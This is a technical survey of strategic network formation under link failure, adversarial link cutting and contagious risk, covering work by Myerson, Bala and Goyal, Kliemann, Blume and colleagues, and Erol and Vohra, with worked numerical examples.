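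In the linking game, the distribution also depends on what the players build. Suppose the adversary waits for the final network and then cuts one of its links, each with equal probability. The lone pair loses its only link, so both players get 0. In a chain, one link survives, so the middle player always gets 30 and each end player gets 30 half the time. The triangle always becomes a chain, with each player equally likely to be in the middle, so each player's expected payoff is (44 + 14 + 14)/3 = 24.

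| Final network | No attack | One link cut |
|---|---|---|
| Single link 12 | 30, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Chain 1–2–3 | 14, 44, 14 | 15, 30, 15 |
| Triangle | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

Players at the ends of a chain still want to complete the triangle, since each would earn 24 instead of 15. A linked pair now has no reason to refuse the third player, because the two would earn nothing on their own. All three links form, the adversary cuts one, and the players earn 72 in total, compared with 60 when there is no attack.

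The attack helps because the players were losing 12 units by refusing links, and the threat removes their reason to refuse. The attack itself does no damage, since the triangle has one more link than the players need to stay connected. The two who would have linked without an attack are worse off, with 24 each instead of 30. But if all three were equally likely to be the one left out, each would expect only 20 before a game without an attack, so all three would prefer the game with one.

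The distribution of failures matters more than their average number. If each link in the triangle survives independently with probability 2/3, one link fails on average, as under the attack. But the players' expected total is 66.7 instead of 72, because sometimes two or three links fail at once.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

If the attack happens with probability q, each player in a lone pair expects 30(1 − q), while each player in the triangle gets 24 whether or not the attack comes. The pair therefore admits the third player as soon as q is above 1/5. The players gain from the threat only if the adversary never cuts more than one link. If he cuts two, they still build the triangle, but only one link survives and they earn 60 in total, no more than without an attack. They also earn 60 in total if he removes a random player instead of a link.

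Link costs must also be low. If each link costs each of its two players more than 15, no links form under the attack, although without it a pair would link at any cost below 30. Hoyer and Haller (2019), in *The Common Enemy Effect under Strategic Network Formation and Disruption*, found a similar result in a different game with costly links, where a threat can produce a more connected network when link costs are low and an empty one when they are high.

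The results here depend little on the Myerson value, the most criticized part of the original game. Ghintran and colleagues study an alternative, the position value, which treats links as the players, gives each link its Shapley value and splits that value equally between the two players it connects. In the chain without failures, the position value gives the middle player 36 and the end players 18 each, instead of 44 and 14. But players in a lone pair or a triangle share their earnings equally under both rules, and the end players of a chain still gain by linking, so the threshold of 0.775 and the outcome under attack stay the same.

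Foresight matters much more. Under pairwise stability, where players consider only the next change, the triangle is the only stable network in the 60/72 game even without an attack. A player in a lone pair links to the third player because this raises her payoff from 30 to 44, and she doesn't anticipate that it will then fall to 24. The attack can't improve on the triangle, and it makes the empty network stable too, because a first link would be cut immediately and gain its two players nothing. In the linking game, two players form that first link because they know that more links will follow. The attack thus solves a problem that only farsighted players have, and it may harm players without foresight.

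### Published work on this question

No published version of the linking game appears to include links that fail or an adversary who attacks them. Direct extensions have changed other parts of the game. For example, Slikker and van den Nouweland changed the cost of links, and Nieva changed how payoffs are divided.

Most research on the expected Myerson value is about how to divide earnings when the probabilities are given, not which links players would choose to build. Chakrabarti and colleagues extend the value to cases where earnings depend on the exact shape of the network and not only on who is connected. Li and Meng (2023) argue that a player's power in the probabilistic network should also affect how a group's earnings are divided. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* is about a fixed network in which the links are the players and share a reward if two given points stay connected.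 In one of its examples, a route of three links, each with a survival probability of 1/2, works with probability 1/8. Adding a direct link of the same quality raises the probability of a connection to 9/16. The Shapley value ranks links by how much they contribute to the connection, which could help a planner decide which ones to protect.

In *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026), political parties choose policy positions that determine which of them are linked, and the Myerson value sets their payoffs. The players therefore influence their links, but the links are reliable.

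The wider field of network formation also moved away from offers made in turn. Gilles treats the simultaneous-announcement game that Myerson described in 1991 as the benchmark for links that need consent. Much of the research on network security studies a single defender who protects a given network or designs a new one, rather than Aumann and Myerson's question of which links self-interested players will build. The security models used to study that question have different payoffs, typically replacing the Myerson value with the reachability benefit that remains after an attack.

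One practical reason may be the amount of calculation. Nine players have 36 possible links and so almost 69 billion possible networks. Calvo and colleagues estimated that a full calculation for nine parties would take about two years on their computer, so they merged some of Spain's smaller parties and treated another as isolated. Counting the players in a component, by contrast, is easy even in a network of thousands.

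## Links that fail at random or are cut by an adversary

In the linking game, pairs decide on links one after another. Later games let all players choose their links at once, so the outcome cannot depend on the order of offers. Myerson's 1991 version still required both players to agree to a link. In 2000, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal let one player buy a link alone, which made it much easier to study how players respond to links that break.

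### Myerson's consent game

In the simultaneous-announcement game, a link forms only if two players name each other, and naming someone does not itself reduce a player's payoff. The empty network is always an equilibrium.

In the 60/72 game, every other network is an equilibrium too. Suppose each player names exactly the players she is linked to. Adding a name has no effect, because the other player has not named her, and removing a name cuts a link, which never raises a player's payoff in this game. Equilibrium therefore rules out none of the eight possible networks, whereas the linking game predicts a single link.

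Gilles reports that Myerson presented the empty equilibrium as a negative result. Gilles himself thinks it shows that pure selfishness undermines cooperation, and he favours models in which players trust each other to respond. The 60/72 game doesn't support this view. Naming everyone can help a selfish player and never hurts her, and if all three players do so, they form the triangle and get 24 each. The empty network is still a Nash equilibrium because a player loses nothing by leaving out someone she expects to leave her out.

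### Links that one player can buy

In Bala and Goyal (2000), *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, links are unilateral, so a player can form the first link in an empty network without anyone else's consent. In the version closest to the later security models, a link costs c, never fails and carries benefits in both directions. A player's payoff is her reachability benefit from other players minus c for each link she bought.

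Every equilibrium of this game is either the empty network or a tree that connects everyone, as Haller, Kamphorst and Sarangi (2005) recount in *(Non-)Existence and Scope of Nash Networks*. No equilibrium contains a cycle, because a player who pays for a link on a cycle could drop it, still reach everyone through the rest of the cycle, and save c.

A network in which only some of the players are connected is not an equilibrium either. Suppose a player in one component pays c for a link that connects her to k more players, so k is at least c. Someone outside the component could buy a link to it at the same price and would gain, because the outsider would reach those k players and the first player too.

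Many different trees remain, but far fewer survive if any change a player makes to her links must leave her strictly worse off. A player who pays for a link to someone with other links can usually move it to one of that person's neighbours and still reach the same players, so she is no worse off. Only the empty network and a star whose centre pays for all the links pass this stricter test. Each of those links brings the centre just one player, so the star requires c to be below 1.

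Players who can rely on their links thus build networks that fall apart when any one link breaks.

### What a backup link is worth

In Bala and Goyal (2000), *A strategic analysis of network reliability*, each link works with probability p, independently of the others. The players pay for their links before they know which ones will work. If the network has m links, player i's expected payoff is

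Σ [ p^|L| (1 − p)^(m − |L|) × (other players i reaches through L) ] − c × (links i bought),

where the sum runs over every set L of links that might survive, and |L| is the number of links in it.

With three players, the end player of a chain reaches the middle player with probability p and the far player with probability p², so she expects to reach p + p² players. In a triangle, she reaches each of the others if their direct link works, or if it fails and both remaining links work. The probability of this is p + (1 − p)p², so she expects to reach 2(p + p² − p³) players. Closing the chain into a triangle therefore gains her

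2(p + p² − p³) − (p + p²) = p(1 − p)(1 + 2p).

At p = 0.9 the gain is 0.252, so she buys the third link if it costs less than that. At p = 1 the gain is 0, and the cycle again adds nothing. The gain is highest, about 0.53, when p is about 0.61. Below that, it falls because links fail so often that a detour rarely works.

Part of the gain comes from replacing a two-link route to the far player with a direct link. At p = 0.9, this raises the probability of a connection by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The remaining 0.162 of the gain comes from having a second route to each player. Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model includes only the first part. It values a player d links away at δ^d, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Kliemann (2012) explains in *The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* that δ^d can be read as the probability that every link on one fixed shortest route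 works. A detour adds no value in the connections model, so the model undervalues cycles as protection against failure.

### When players build too few links

The player who buys the third link pays its full price, but the other two also benefit. The other end player gains as much as the buyer, and the middle player gains 2p²(1 − p) because she has a second route to each of them.

| p | Gain to the buyer | Gain to all three players |
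|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.666 |
| 0.8 | 0.416 | 1.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.528 | 1.344 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.798 |

At p = 0.9, a third link that costs between 0.252 and 0.666 would benefit the group, but nobody buys it. At a cost of 0.4, for example, the chain is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 4.42. The triangle would give 4.69, but it isn't an equilibrium, because whoever paid for a link could save 0.4 by dropping it and lose only 0.252.

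Bala and Goyal found more generally that equilibrium networks may have fewer links than would be best for the group when costs and reliability are at intermediate levels. If costs are very low or very high, or if links are very reliable, there is almost no conflict between what is stable and what is best.

### Why large societies build backups

The larger the society, the more people a backup link keeps within reach. Take a star with n players, and suppose one of the outer players buys a link to another outer player. If her own link to the centre fails, she can now reach the centre through her new neighbour, and everyone else through the centre. Working this out from the payoff formula, her gain is

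p(1 − p)[1 + 2p + (n − 3)p²].

With three players, this is the earlier result for the chain. At p = 0.9, each additional player raises the value of the backup link by 0.0729. If a link costs 1, an outer player would not buy the backup in a star of 13, where it is worth 0.98 to her, but she would in a star of 14, where it is worth 1.05. With a hundred players, it is worth more than 7.

Bala and Goyal proved that in a large society with unreliable, moderately expensive links, both the equilibrium networks and the best networks for the group are "super-connected", meaning that they stay connected after the loss of any one link. This reverses the earlier result that every link is essential when links are perfectly reliable.

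A network that can survive the loss of any one link may still break apart when links fail independently. A cycle of a hundred players stays connected if it loses one link, but if each link works with probability 0.9, ten links fail on average and the cycle breaks into about ten pieces. Some later work also uses "superconnected" in a weaker sense. Billand, Bravard and Sarangi (2006), in *Heterogeneity in Nash Networks*, call a network superconnected if it has at least one link it can lose without becoming disconnected. A triangle with a fourth player attached to one corner meets this definition, although losing the fourth player's only link would disconnect the network.

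Billand, Bravard and colleagues later studied a game in which players may stop functioning, and identified conditions under which equilibrium networks stay connected after losing k players.

The theorem describes what equilibria look like if they exist. Bala and Goyal showed that one always exists with three players, but Haller and colleagues still listed the question as open for larger groups in 2005. Existence is easy to prove when links are perfectly reliable and all cost the same. Players start from the empty network and add profitable links between separate components. Each new link brings more people within reach of the existing links, which makes those links more valuable, so nobody wants to drop one. The process stops after at most n − 1 links. This argument fails when links are unreliable, because a new link can provide a detour that makes an older one less valuable.

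### Unequal failure rates

Haller and Sarangi (2005), in *Nash networks with heterogeneous links*, gave each link its own probability of working, p_ij. The clear predictions then no longer hold. According to Billand and colleagues' summary, any network can be an equilibrium for some set of failure rates, provided that no link has two buyers.

For example, any network of ten players is an equilibrium if its links work with probability 1%, all other links work with probability 0.01%, and each link costs 0.008. A link in the network is worth almost 0.01 to its buyer, because she is very unlikely to have another working route to the same player, so she keeps it. Any other link is worth at most 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009, because it almost never works and can connect her to at most nine players, so nobody buys it.

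Links that fail 99% of the time are an extreme case, but the construction needs only two levels of reliability. Billand, Bravard and Sarangi (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Link Imperfections in Nash Networks*, proved that two levels are enough for several kinds of differences between links or players, and called this an "anything goes" result. They saw it as answering Jackson's complaint that game-theoretic models predict overly simple networks. But a model that can produce any network explains a particular one only if the failure rates are measured separately, because rates fitted to the observed links would always reproduce them.

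There may also be no equilibrium in which players don't randomize. Haller and colleagues constructed a four-player example in which every link costs 0.95. Reaching player 3 is worth 64, far more than reaching anyone else. Player 1 always links to player 4, and player 4 always links to player 3. This leaves two decisions:

- Player 1 wants to link to player 2 only if player 2 has a link to player 3. Otherwise the link is worth just 0.8 to her.
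- Player 2 wants to link to player 3 only if player 1 has not linked to her. If player 1 has, player 2 can already reach player 3 through players 1 and 4.

When player 2 buys her link, player 1 buys hers. Player 2 then drops her link, player 1 does the same, and player 2 wants to buy again. The example depends on the tiny difference between the value of player 2's link without the detour (0.95011) and with it (0.94918). It proves that an equilibrium can fail to exist, but not that this is likely. An equilibrium would exist if players could randomize.

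### An adversary who cuts exactly one link

Independent failures are a reasonable model of wear, maintenance or natural disasters. Kliemann instead studied an adversary with limited means, who examines the finished network and deletes exactly one link. The players know the probability that the adversary would delete each link in any given network.

Players in this model minimize costs. Player v's cost is

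C_v = α × (links v bought) + Σ Pr(e) × rel(e, v),

where α is the price of a link, the sum runs over all links e in the network, Pr(e) is the probability that the adversary deletes e, and rel(e, v) is the number of players whom v can reach only through e. The sum is the expected number of players she loses. Only a bridge, a link whose removal disconnects the network, can contribute to it. For a link on a cycle, rel(e, v) is 0 because there is another way round.

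If the network is disconnected before the attack, every player's cost is infinite. This rules out the empty network, which is often an equilibrium when players care only about how many others they reach.

Kliemann analysed two adversaries in detail. The uniform adversary, which he calls "simple-minded", picks each link with equal probability. The worst-case or "smart" adversary picks a link whose loss separates the most pairs of players, and chooses at random if several links tie.

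A cycle protects completely against either of them, because no single cut disconnects anyone. Its n links cost the group nα. A tree has one link fewer, but every cut then separates at least one player from the other n − 1. She loses n − 1 players and each of them loses her, so the total loss is at least 2(n − 1). The cycle is therefore best for the group if α is at most 2(n − 1). If α is larger, a star is best, with a total cost of (n − 1)(α + 2).

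### Cycles and stars at the same price

Kliemann proved that with n ≥ 9 players, the game has an equilibrium at every link price α, against either adversary. A cycle in which each player buys the link to the next is an equilibrium if α is at most ½⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, and a star whose centre buys all the links is an equilibrium if α is at least 2 − 1/(n − 1). With nine players, the cycle is an equilibrium at prices up to 2 and the star at prices of 1.875 or more, so together they cover every price.

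In larger groups the two ranges overlap widely. Suppose a hundred players can buy links at a price of 10. If a player in the cycle dropped her link, the network would become a chain with her at one end, and she would expect to lose her connection to 50 players, so she keeps the link. In the star, the adversary cuts off one outer player at random. An outer player loses all 99 others with probability 1/99 and loses just one otherwise, an expected loss of 1.99, so she won't pay 10 for another link. The star costs the group 1,188 and the cycle 1,000, but no single player gains by moving the network from one towards the other.

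If each link works with probability p = 0.9 and links cost 1, the outer players want backup links once the star has 14 players, and the value of a backup keeps growing with the number of players. But if an adversary cuts one link, an outer player's expected loss stays below 2 however large the star is, because each additional link makes it less likely that the adversary will cut hers. Bala and Goyal's result that large societies build backups therefore depends on the number of failures growing with the network.

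### Why equilibrium networks have no chords

A chord is a link that joins two players on a cycle but is not part of the cycle, like the diagonal of a square. It does not protect anyone against a single cut, because the cycle already provides a second route.

For the worst-case adversary, this rules out chords in equilibrium. Removing a chord does not create or remove any bridges, so the adversary's best targets stay the same. The chord's owner can therefore remove it and save α without changing her risk.

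The uniform adversary makes the proof harder because a chord can draw the attack away from a bridge. In a network with m links, he hits a particular bridge with probability 1/m. If the owner of a chord drops it, this probability rises to 1/(m − 1), so she might prefer to keep paying for a link that is otherwise useless.

Kliemann showed that the chord's owner can do better by spending the same money on a link that puts a bridge on a cycle. The number of links stays the same, so the decoy effect doesn't change, and the adversary has fewer bridges to hit. This doesn't work if the only bridge leads from the owner to a player with no other links, since the owner can't build a second link to the same player. But that player is in much greater danger than the owner, so if the chord is worth at least α to its owner as a decoy, a second link is worth more than α to that player, who would buy one.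 In both cases some player wants to change the network, so it is not an equilibrium.

A network of n players without chords has at most 2n − 1 links. Equilibrium networks can therefore contain some unnecessary links, but their total number of links is at most about twice that of a cycle.

### How costly the equilibria are

Kliemann's argument that equilibria can't be much worse than the best network bounds both the spending on links and the damage from the attack. The limit on links keeps total spending on them below 2nα, while the best network costs close to nα or more. To bound the damage from the uniform adversary, he uses the fact that a route crossing many bridges puts the players at its ends at high risk, which they can remove by linking to each other. So in equilibrium no route can cross more than 8α bridges, and the players' expected losses total at most 8nα.

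The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Adding the two limits shows that it is at most 10 + o(1) against the uniform adversary, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. With a hundred players, the bound is about 10.1. A separate argument gives a bound of 8 + o(1) against the worst-case adversary. The 2012 version improved these bounds from 15 + o(1) and 9 + o(1) in Kliemann's 2011 article of the same title. The best equilibrium costs at most 1 + 8/(n − 2) times the lowest possible cost.

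These bounds are probably higher than necessary. With a hundred players and a link price of 2, the star costs 396 and the cycle 200, a ratio of 1.98. Against the worst-case adversary, a chain can also be an equilibrium when the link price α is at least n/2. At a price of 50, a chain of a hundred players costs 9,950, since the adversary cuts it in the middle and everyone loses contact with 50 players. The cycle would cost 5,000. The star and the chain each cost about twice as much as the best network, well below the eight or ten times that the bounds allow.

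The proofs also depend heavily on the adversary cutting only one link. A cycle gives complete protection against one cut with the fewest links, but two cuts are enough to split it. Kliemann left the case of several cuts open and called it one of the most intriguing problems in the model.

### What happens when links need consent

The bounds of 8 and 10 apply to unilateral links. Kliemann also analysed consent links, for which both players pay α, and required networks to be pairwise stable. Against the uniform adversary, he showed that the price of anarchy grows no faster than √(n/α) when α is above 1/2, but he did not know whether it grows that fast. Against the worst-case adversary, it can grow in proportion to n, the fastest growth possible in this model at a fixed link price.

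His example has three stars, each joined by one link to the same central player. With a hundred players, the stars have 34, 33 and 32 members. The adversary always cuts off the largest star, so each of its members loses contact with 66 players and everyone else loses contact with 34. A player in the largest star would like to link to someone in the second star. That would put the link the adversary cuts on a cycle, so the adversary would cut off the third star instead. Her loss would fall from 66 to 32, but her partner's would only fall from 34 to 32. If the price of a link is above 2, the partner refuses, and nobody else outside the largest star would gain more.

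If each player pays 3 for a link, this network costs the group 5,082, about 8.5 times the 600 for a cycle. With a thousand players arranged in the same way, the ratio rises to about 75. If one player could buy a link alone, a member of the largest star would immediately buy one.

A side payment would also solve the problem, as in Nieva's variant of the linking game, since one player gains 34 from the link and the other falls just short of breaking even. Kliemann leaves models in which players can pay each other for links for further work. The large difference between unilateral and consent links may be due as much to the ban on payments as to the need for consent.

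### Short routes and several routes

In all of these models, the distance between two players doesn't matter as long as they stay connected, which favours long cycles. In a cycle of a hundred players, cutting one link leaves two former neighbours 99 links apart, but neither is worse off in Kliemann's model. The added distance would matter a great deal for a phone call or a delivery.

Some later models therefore reward short routes that survive a failure. In *Formation Games of Reliable Networks*, Meirom, Mannor and Orda (2015) modelled the large and small networks that make up the Internet as players who care about reliability as well as distance. They used the game to explain why certain small patterns of links are common in the Internet, and compared its predictions with real data. In *On Selfish Creation of Robust Networks*, Chauhan and colleagues (2016) modelled players who want both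 a central position and protection against the random failure of one link. They found that equilibrium networks can take many different forms, and extended methods from older distance models to bound the price of anarchy.

Players may also want several separate routes. Anshelevich and Caskurlu, in *Price of Stability in Survivable Network Design*, studied players who share the costs of links. Each player wants to connect a pair of points by two routes that share no link, so at least one route stays intact if any single link fails.

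In *Flow-Based Network Creation Games*, Echzell and colleagues (2020) let the number of routes depend on the players' choices. Players have a limited budget for links and try to maximize the minimum cut between themselves and others, which is the smallest number of links whose removal would separate them. The minimum cut between any two players is 1 in a tree and 2 in a cycle. With a larger minimum cut, an attacker has to cut more links, and the network can carry more traffic. Some equilibrium is always as good as the best possible network, and even the worst achieves at least roughly half of the optimum. The budgets help explain why self-interest does so little harm. Unlike in Bala and Goyal's reliability model, players gain nothing by saving money and leaving protection to others, so they may as well spend their whole budget on links.

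In each of these games, the damage stops at the failed link. In other models, such as that of Goyal and colleagues, an attack can spread from player to player along the remaining links, so an extra link may expose a player to more danger than it protects her from.

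## Contagious failure with no protection for sale

In the models of link failure above, an extra link could waste its buyer's money but not endanger her. In *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk* (Blume, Easley and colleagues, 2011), links cost nothing and benefit the two players they join, but failures can spread along them. For example, a bank earns interest on a loan to another bank, but it may fail if that bank's own borrowers default. Members of a clandestine organisation help one another, but a captured member may expose the rest.

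### The payoff

A link needs the consent of both players. Once the network has formed, each player fails on her own with probability q, and each link is "live", meaning that it transmits failure, with probability p. A player also fails if a chain of live links connects her to someone who failed on her own.

A player who survives receives a for each of her links. A player who fails receives nothing from her links and gets −b. If she has d links and fails with probability φ, her expected payoff is

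a·d(1 − φ) − bφ = a·d − (a·d + b)φ.

The right-hand side shows that if she fails, she loses b and the income from all her links. She loses nothing from a partner's failure unless it spreads to her.

Suppose a = 3, b = 100 and p = q = 0.1. An isolated player fails with probability 0.1, so her expected payoff is −10. A player in a linked pair survives if she doesn't fail on her own and no failure spreads from her partner. Her probability of failure is therefore φ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109, and her expected payoff is 3 × 0.891 − 100 × 0.109, or about −8.2. Each player gains about 1.8 from the link.

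### When linking is a real decision

Blume and colleagues restrict the numbers so that players have a reason to link and a reason to stop:

- **a > bpq.** Otherwise the risk from even an isolated partner would outweigh the benefit, and no links would form.
- **a < bp.** Otherwise a player would want to link even with someone she knew was going to fail.
- **a < bq.** Otherwise she would want to link even if her partner's failure was certain to reach her.

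In the example, bpq is 1, a is 3, and both bp and bq are 10. The theorems require p and q to be small, and a to be many times larger than bpq and many times smaller than bp and bq. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism better than the size of the effects.

### The threshold at 1/p

A failed player with d links passes her failure on to about pd partners. If pd is below 1, each failure causes less than one more on average, and the chain soon dies out. It reaches about two players in total when pd is 0.5 and about ten when pd is 0.9. If pd is above 1, the chain has a real chance of spreading to a large share of the group. The critical number of links per player is therefore about 1/p.

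Mathematicians have long known this threshold for networks in which any two players may be joined. Blume and colleagues had to prove a version for networks of any shape. They start from one player and keep a queue of players reachable through live links. At each step they take one player off the queue and add every new player her live links reach. If everyone has at least (1 + ε)/p links, where ε is any fixed positive number, each step adds more than one player on average. The queue then tends to grow, and the search finds a fixed fraction of 1/p players with a probability that doesn't shrink as p does.

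Blume and colleagues judge a network by the payoff of its worst-off player, not by the sum of payoffs. The threshold limits this minimum payoff to about a/p in any network. To give everybody more than (1 + ε)a/p, a network needs more than (1 + ε)/p links per player, which puts everyone past the threshold. A player then has a substantial chance of being connected by live links to so many others that one of them is likely to make her fail. Because a is so much smaller than bp and bq, her expected loss from the extra risk exceeds what all her links earn, and she would be better off alone.

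### Separate groups and random partners

When p = q, players can do slightly better than a/p by forming separate, fully linked groups in which each player has slightly more than 1/p links. They cannot do so if each player chooses only a number of partners and the partners are assigned at random. Blume and colleagues compare the first arrangement to a clustered market, where people trade within their own community, and the second to an anonymous market.

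Just past the threshold, live links join a small share of the players, θ, into one large cluster. In a separate group, a player is in serious danger only if she belongs to this cluster and somebody in it fails on her own. Each has a probability of about θ, so she fails with probability of about θ². In a very large random network, the cluster extends across the whole population and is almost certain to contain an initial failure. Everyone in it then fails, so a player's probability of failure is about θ.

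The difference is very large when θ is small. Suppose p is very small, a is one hundredth of bp, and each player has 0.1% more than 1/p links. The additional links add 0.001a/p to her payoff. The risk of failure lowers her payoff by about 0.0004a/p in a separate group and by about 0.2a/p in a random network.

### Why two players spoil the best groups

The best groups do not last, because members of different groups want to link. The next table shows this for a = 3, b = 100 and p = q = 0.1, with all players in separate, fully linked groups of equal size. The figures in this table and the one after it are original calculations.

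| Group size | Chance of failing | Payoff per player | Gain to each of two players who link across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | −10.00 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 13.1% | −5.32 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 18.0% | −3.20 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 22.5% | −3.93 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 25.3% | −5.10 | −0.21 |
| 12 | 31.8% | −9.31 | −0.90 |

Groups of seven are best. Suppose a member of one such group links with a member of another. Each of the two earns 3 more if she survives, but her chance of failing rises from 18.0% to 19.4%. Each gains 0.68 on balance, so both agree to the link.

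The other twelve players have no say in the link and receive nothing from it. Because a failure in either group can now spread to the other, each of the twelve becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to fail, which lowers her payoff by 0.23. Together the twelve lose 2.8, while the two who linked gain 1.4.

Economists call such an effect on third parties a negative externality. In the lecture slides *Social Cogitation, Contagious Risk and Network formation*, Tardos, one of the model's creators, compares the result to the tragedy of the commons, with the chance of survival as the shared resource that players overuse. *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* describes the same problem among banks, which may lend too much because they ignore the consequences for banks outside the contract. In that model, banks may also spread their loans among too few borrowers, so the externality doesn't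 always produce too many links.

Groups of ten are stable. Each member already fails with probability 25.3%, and only this risk deters outsiders from linking with her. She still prefers her group to isolation, which would give her a payoff of −10. Groups of 11 and 12 are stable for the same reasons, but members of a group of 13 would rather leave.

### How much of the payoff is lost

Moving from groups of seven to groups of ten lowers each player's payoff from −3.20 to −5.10. Players in groups of ten still get 72% of the gain over isolation that the best groups would give them. The loss is far greater when p is very small and a is far below bp.

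A player with d links is just indifferent to another link when its benefit a equals the added risk pφ times what she would lose by failing, a·d + b. (This leaves out a term that becomes negligible when p is small.) At that point,

(a·d + b)φ = a/p.

The left-hand side is her total expected loss from failure, so her payoff is a·d − a/p. If she has 5% more than 1/p links, for example, her payoff is only 5% of a/p. The next table gives the result for separate groups when p and q are equal and shrink towards zero.

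| bp divided by a | Best groups: links per player | Best groups: payoff | Smallest stable groups: links per player | Smallest stable groups: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.012/p | 1.006 a/p | 1.188/p | 0.188 a/p |
| 100 | 1.001/p | 1.001 a/p | 1.053/p | 0.053 a/p |
| 1,000 | 1.000/p | 1.000 a/p | 1.016/p | 0.016 a/p |

In the middle row, stable groups are only about 5% larger than the best ones, yet their members lose about 95% of the payoff. Larger stable groups do even worse.

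Blume and colleagues prove that every stable network with enough players suffers this loss. Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that everyone in a stable network keeps a substantial share of a/p. If two unlinked players both have room for another link, at least one must have a failure probability of about a/(bp) or more, since otherwise they would link. All low-risk players with room for more links must therefore be linked to one another, which limits them to a single group.

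Everyone else has more than 1/p links. Some have reached the maximum number of links, which the model sets above 1/p. The rest are at high risk, which lowers their payoffs by about a/p, so they need more than 1/p links for a net gain. In a large enough network, some player is far from the low-risk group and is surrounded only by these heavily linked players. Failures spread easily there, so she would be better off alone, which contradicts the assumption.

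### What the result depends on

The theorem limits only the payoff of the worst-off player. Blume and colleagues point out that a stable network can contain one group of the best size among larger groups. In the example, a group of seven can survive among groups of ten because its members refuse to link with players in the larger, riskier groups. A second group of seven would destabilize the network, since the two groups of seven would link with each other. The inefficiency also appears when welfare is measured by the sum of payoffs. In groups of equal size, the worst-off player's payoff is also the average, and the link between two groups of seven lowers the sum.

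The proof requires more than Δ^(Δ+2) players, where Δ is the maximum number of links each player can have. If that maximum is 20, the threshold is about 4 × 10^28 players. Separate groups can be stable with far fewer players, so the loss can also occur in small populations. But the proof doesn't rule out that a realistic number of players could form some other stable network that preserves more of the payoff.

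The maximum keeps any one player from dominating the network. Without it, a player in the example could link to 100 otherwise isolated partners and expect a payoff of about 32, while each partner would expect −13.5. The partners would leave, so this star would be unstable even without the maximum.

The level of the maximum matters more. If nobody could have more than 0.95/p links, players could form separate groups in which everyone has reached the limit and cannot add a link. For very small p and q, they would keep nearly 95% of a/p. In the example, a limit of six links makes the groups of seven stable. A regulator who knew p could therefore prevent most of the loss by limiting links. *Network formation and its Impact on Systemic Risk* (Erol, 2016) reports work with Guillermo Ordoñez in which capital requirements for banks indirectly act as such a limit.

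Blume and colleagues also use an unusual definition of stability, under which a player can cut all her links or none. They defend it for settings where a player can withdraw entirely but can't break individual agreements. A stricter definition would let her cut any of her links. Fewer networks would be stable, so the upper limit on payoffs would still hold, but Blume and colleagues left open whether any network would be stable at all. In the example, groups of ten are stable under this definition, since a member's payoff rises with each of the nine links she keeps.

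Complete groups may also lose their advantage if failures spread differently. In this model, a single failed partner can make a player fail. Tardos notes that in some settings a player may withstand one failed partner but not several. Blume and colleagues later studied this kind of contagion and found cases in which tree-like networks do better than complete groups, and others in which neither is best.

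In *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019), failures also cross links with some probability, but players receive the reachability benefit. Before any attack, one link to a connected group gives a player the same benefit as links to all its members, so players have much less reason to build the dense groups that form when every link adds a benefit.

Players can reduce their risk only by having fewer links or safer partners. If a member of a group of ten could become immune, her payoff would rise from −5.10 to 27, so she would pay up to 32 for immunity. She would also stop passing failures on to others. Her own payoff doesn't include this benefit, which matters in later models where players can buy protection.

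### Isolated clusters that contain contagion

Erol and Vohra (2014), in *Network Formation and Systemic Risk*, find a much more favorable result. In their model, firms form joint ventures, each of which turns out well with probability α and badly otherwise. Each firm then decides whether to continue or to default on all its ventures at once. In the basic version, a firm defaults if even one of its ventures goes badly or one of its partners defaults, so a single bad link makes every firm in its component default.

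A firm with d links in a component of e links expects to earn d × α^e, in units of what one successful link pays. In a complete group of d + 1 firms, e = d(d + 1)/2. If α = 0.9, a firm expects to earn 1.46 in a group of three, 1.59 in a group of four and 1.39 in a group of five, so groups of four are best.

Two firms in different groups of four do not want to link. Each would have four links instead of three, but their joint component would have 13 links, any of which could ruin everyone in it. Each firm's payoff would fall from 1.59 to 4 × 0.9^13, or 1.02. A player who links to another group here takes on all of that group's risk, rather than a small part of it as in the model of Blume and colleagues, so she bears the same added risk as the rest of her own group.

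Erol and Vohra also let any set of firms reorganize together, which prevents groups from being too large. If only one or two firms could act at a time, groups of six would also be stable, with a payoff of 1.03 per firm. When larger sets can act, four of the six firms leave and form their own group. If the number of firms is a multiple of the best group size, the only networks stable against every such move consist of separate, densely linked groups of that size, so failure cannot spread from one group to another. These networks also maximize the sum of payoffs.

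Letting players reorganize would not be enough to help them in the Blume example. Seven members of a group of ten could leave and raise their payoffs from −5.10 to −3.20, but then pairs from different groups of seven would link again. No arrangement into separate complete groups of equal size withstands both kinds of move, because players in different groups gain by linking if the groups have fewer than ten members, and seven members of a group gain by leaving if it has ten or more.

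Erol and Vohra show that the good result depends on extreme contagion. They also consider the opposite case, where a firm whose own ventures all go well defaults only if all its partners default. Firms then have little reason to worry about firms beyond their immediate partners, and nearly all firms in large stable networks have almost twice the efficient number of links. At α = 0.955, for example, the efficient number is 11 and the stable number is 21.

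Bougheas (2021), in *Contagion in Networks*, reaches a similar result with a variant of the Blume model. A shock reaches everyone connected to its victim, although it may do less damage at greater distances. When any set of players can reorganize, the only stable networks consist of separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. No other network could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Bougheas considers such groups a good description of people avoiding disease or of clandestine cells, but a poor one of finance, where most institutions are connected but not all are linked directly. If shocks travel along links in only one direction, connected but incomplete networks can be stable, but stability and efficiency may conflict.

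Grouping firms efficiently doesn't make a collapse of the whole system unlikely. In Erol and Vohra's basic model, firms form larger groups when their ventures are safer. With 12 firms and α = 0.8, the best arrangement is four groups of three, and all 12 firms default with probability 5.7%. At α = 0.9, they form three groups of four, and the probability rises to 10.3%. The firms accept the higher risk because their expected payoffs are also higher.

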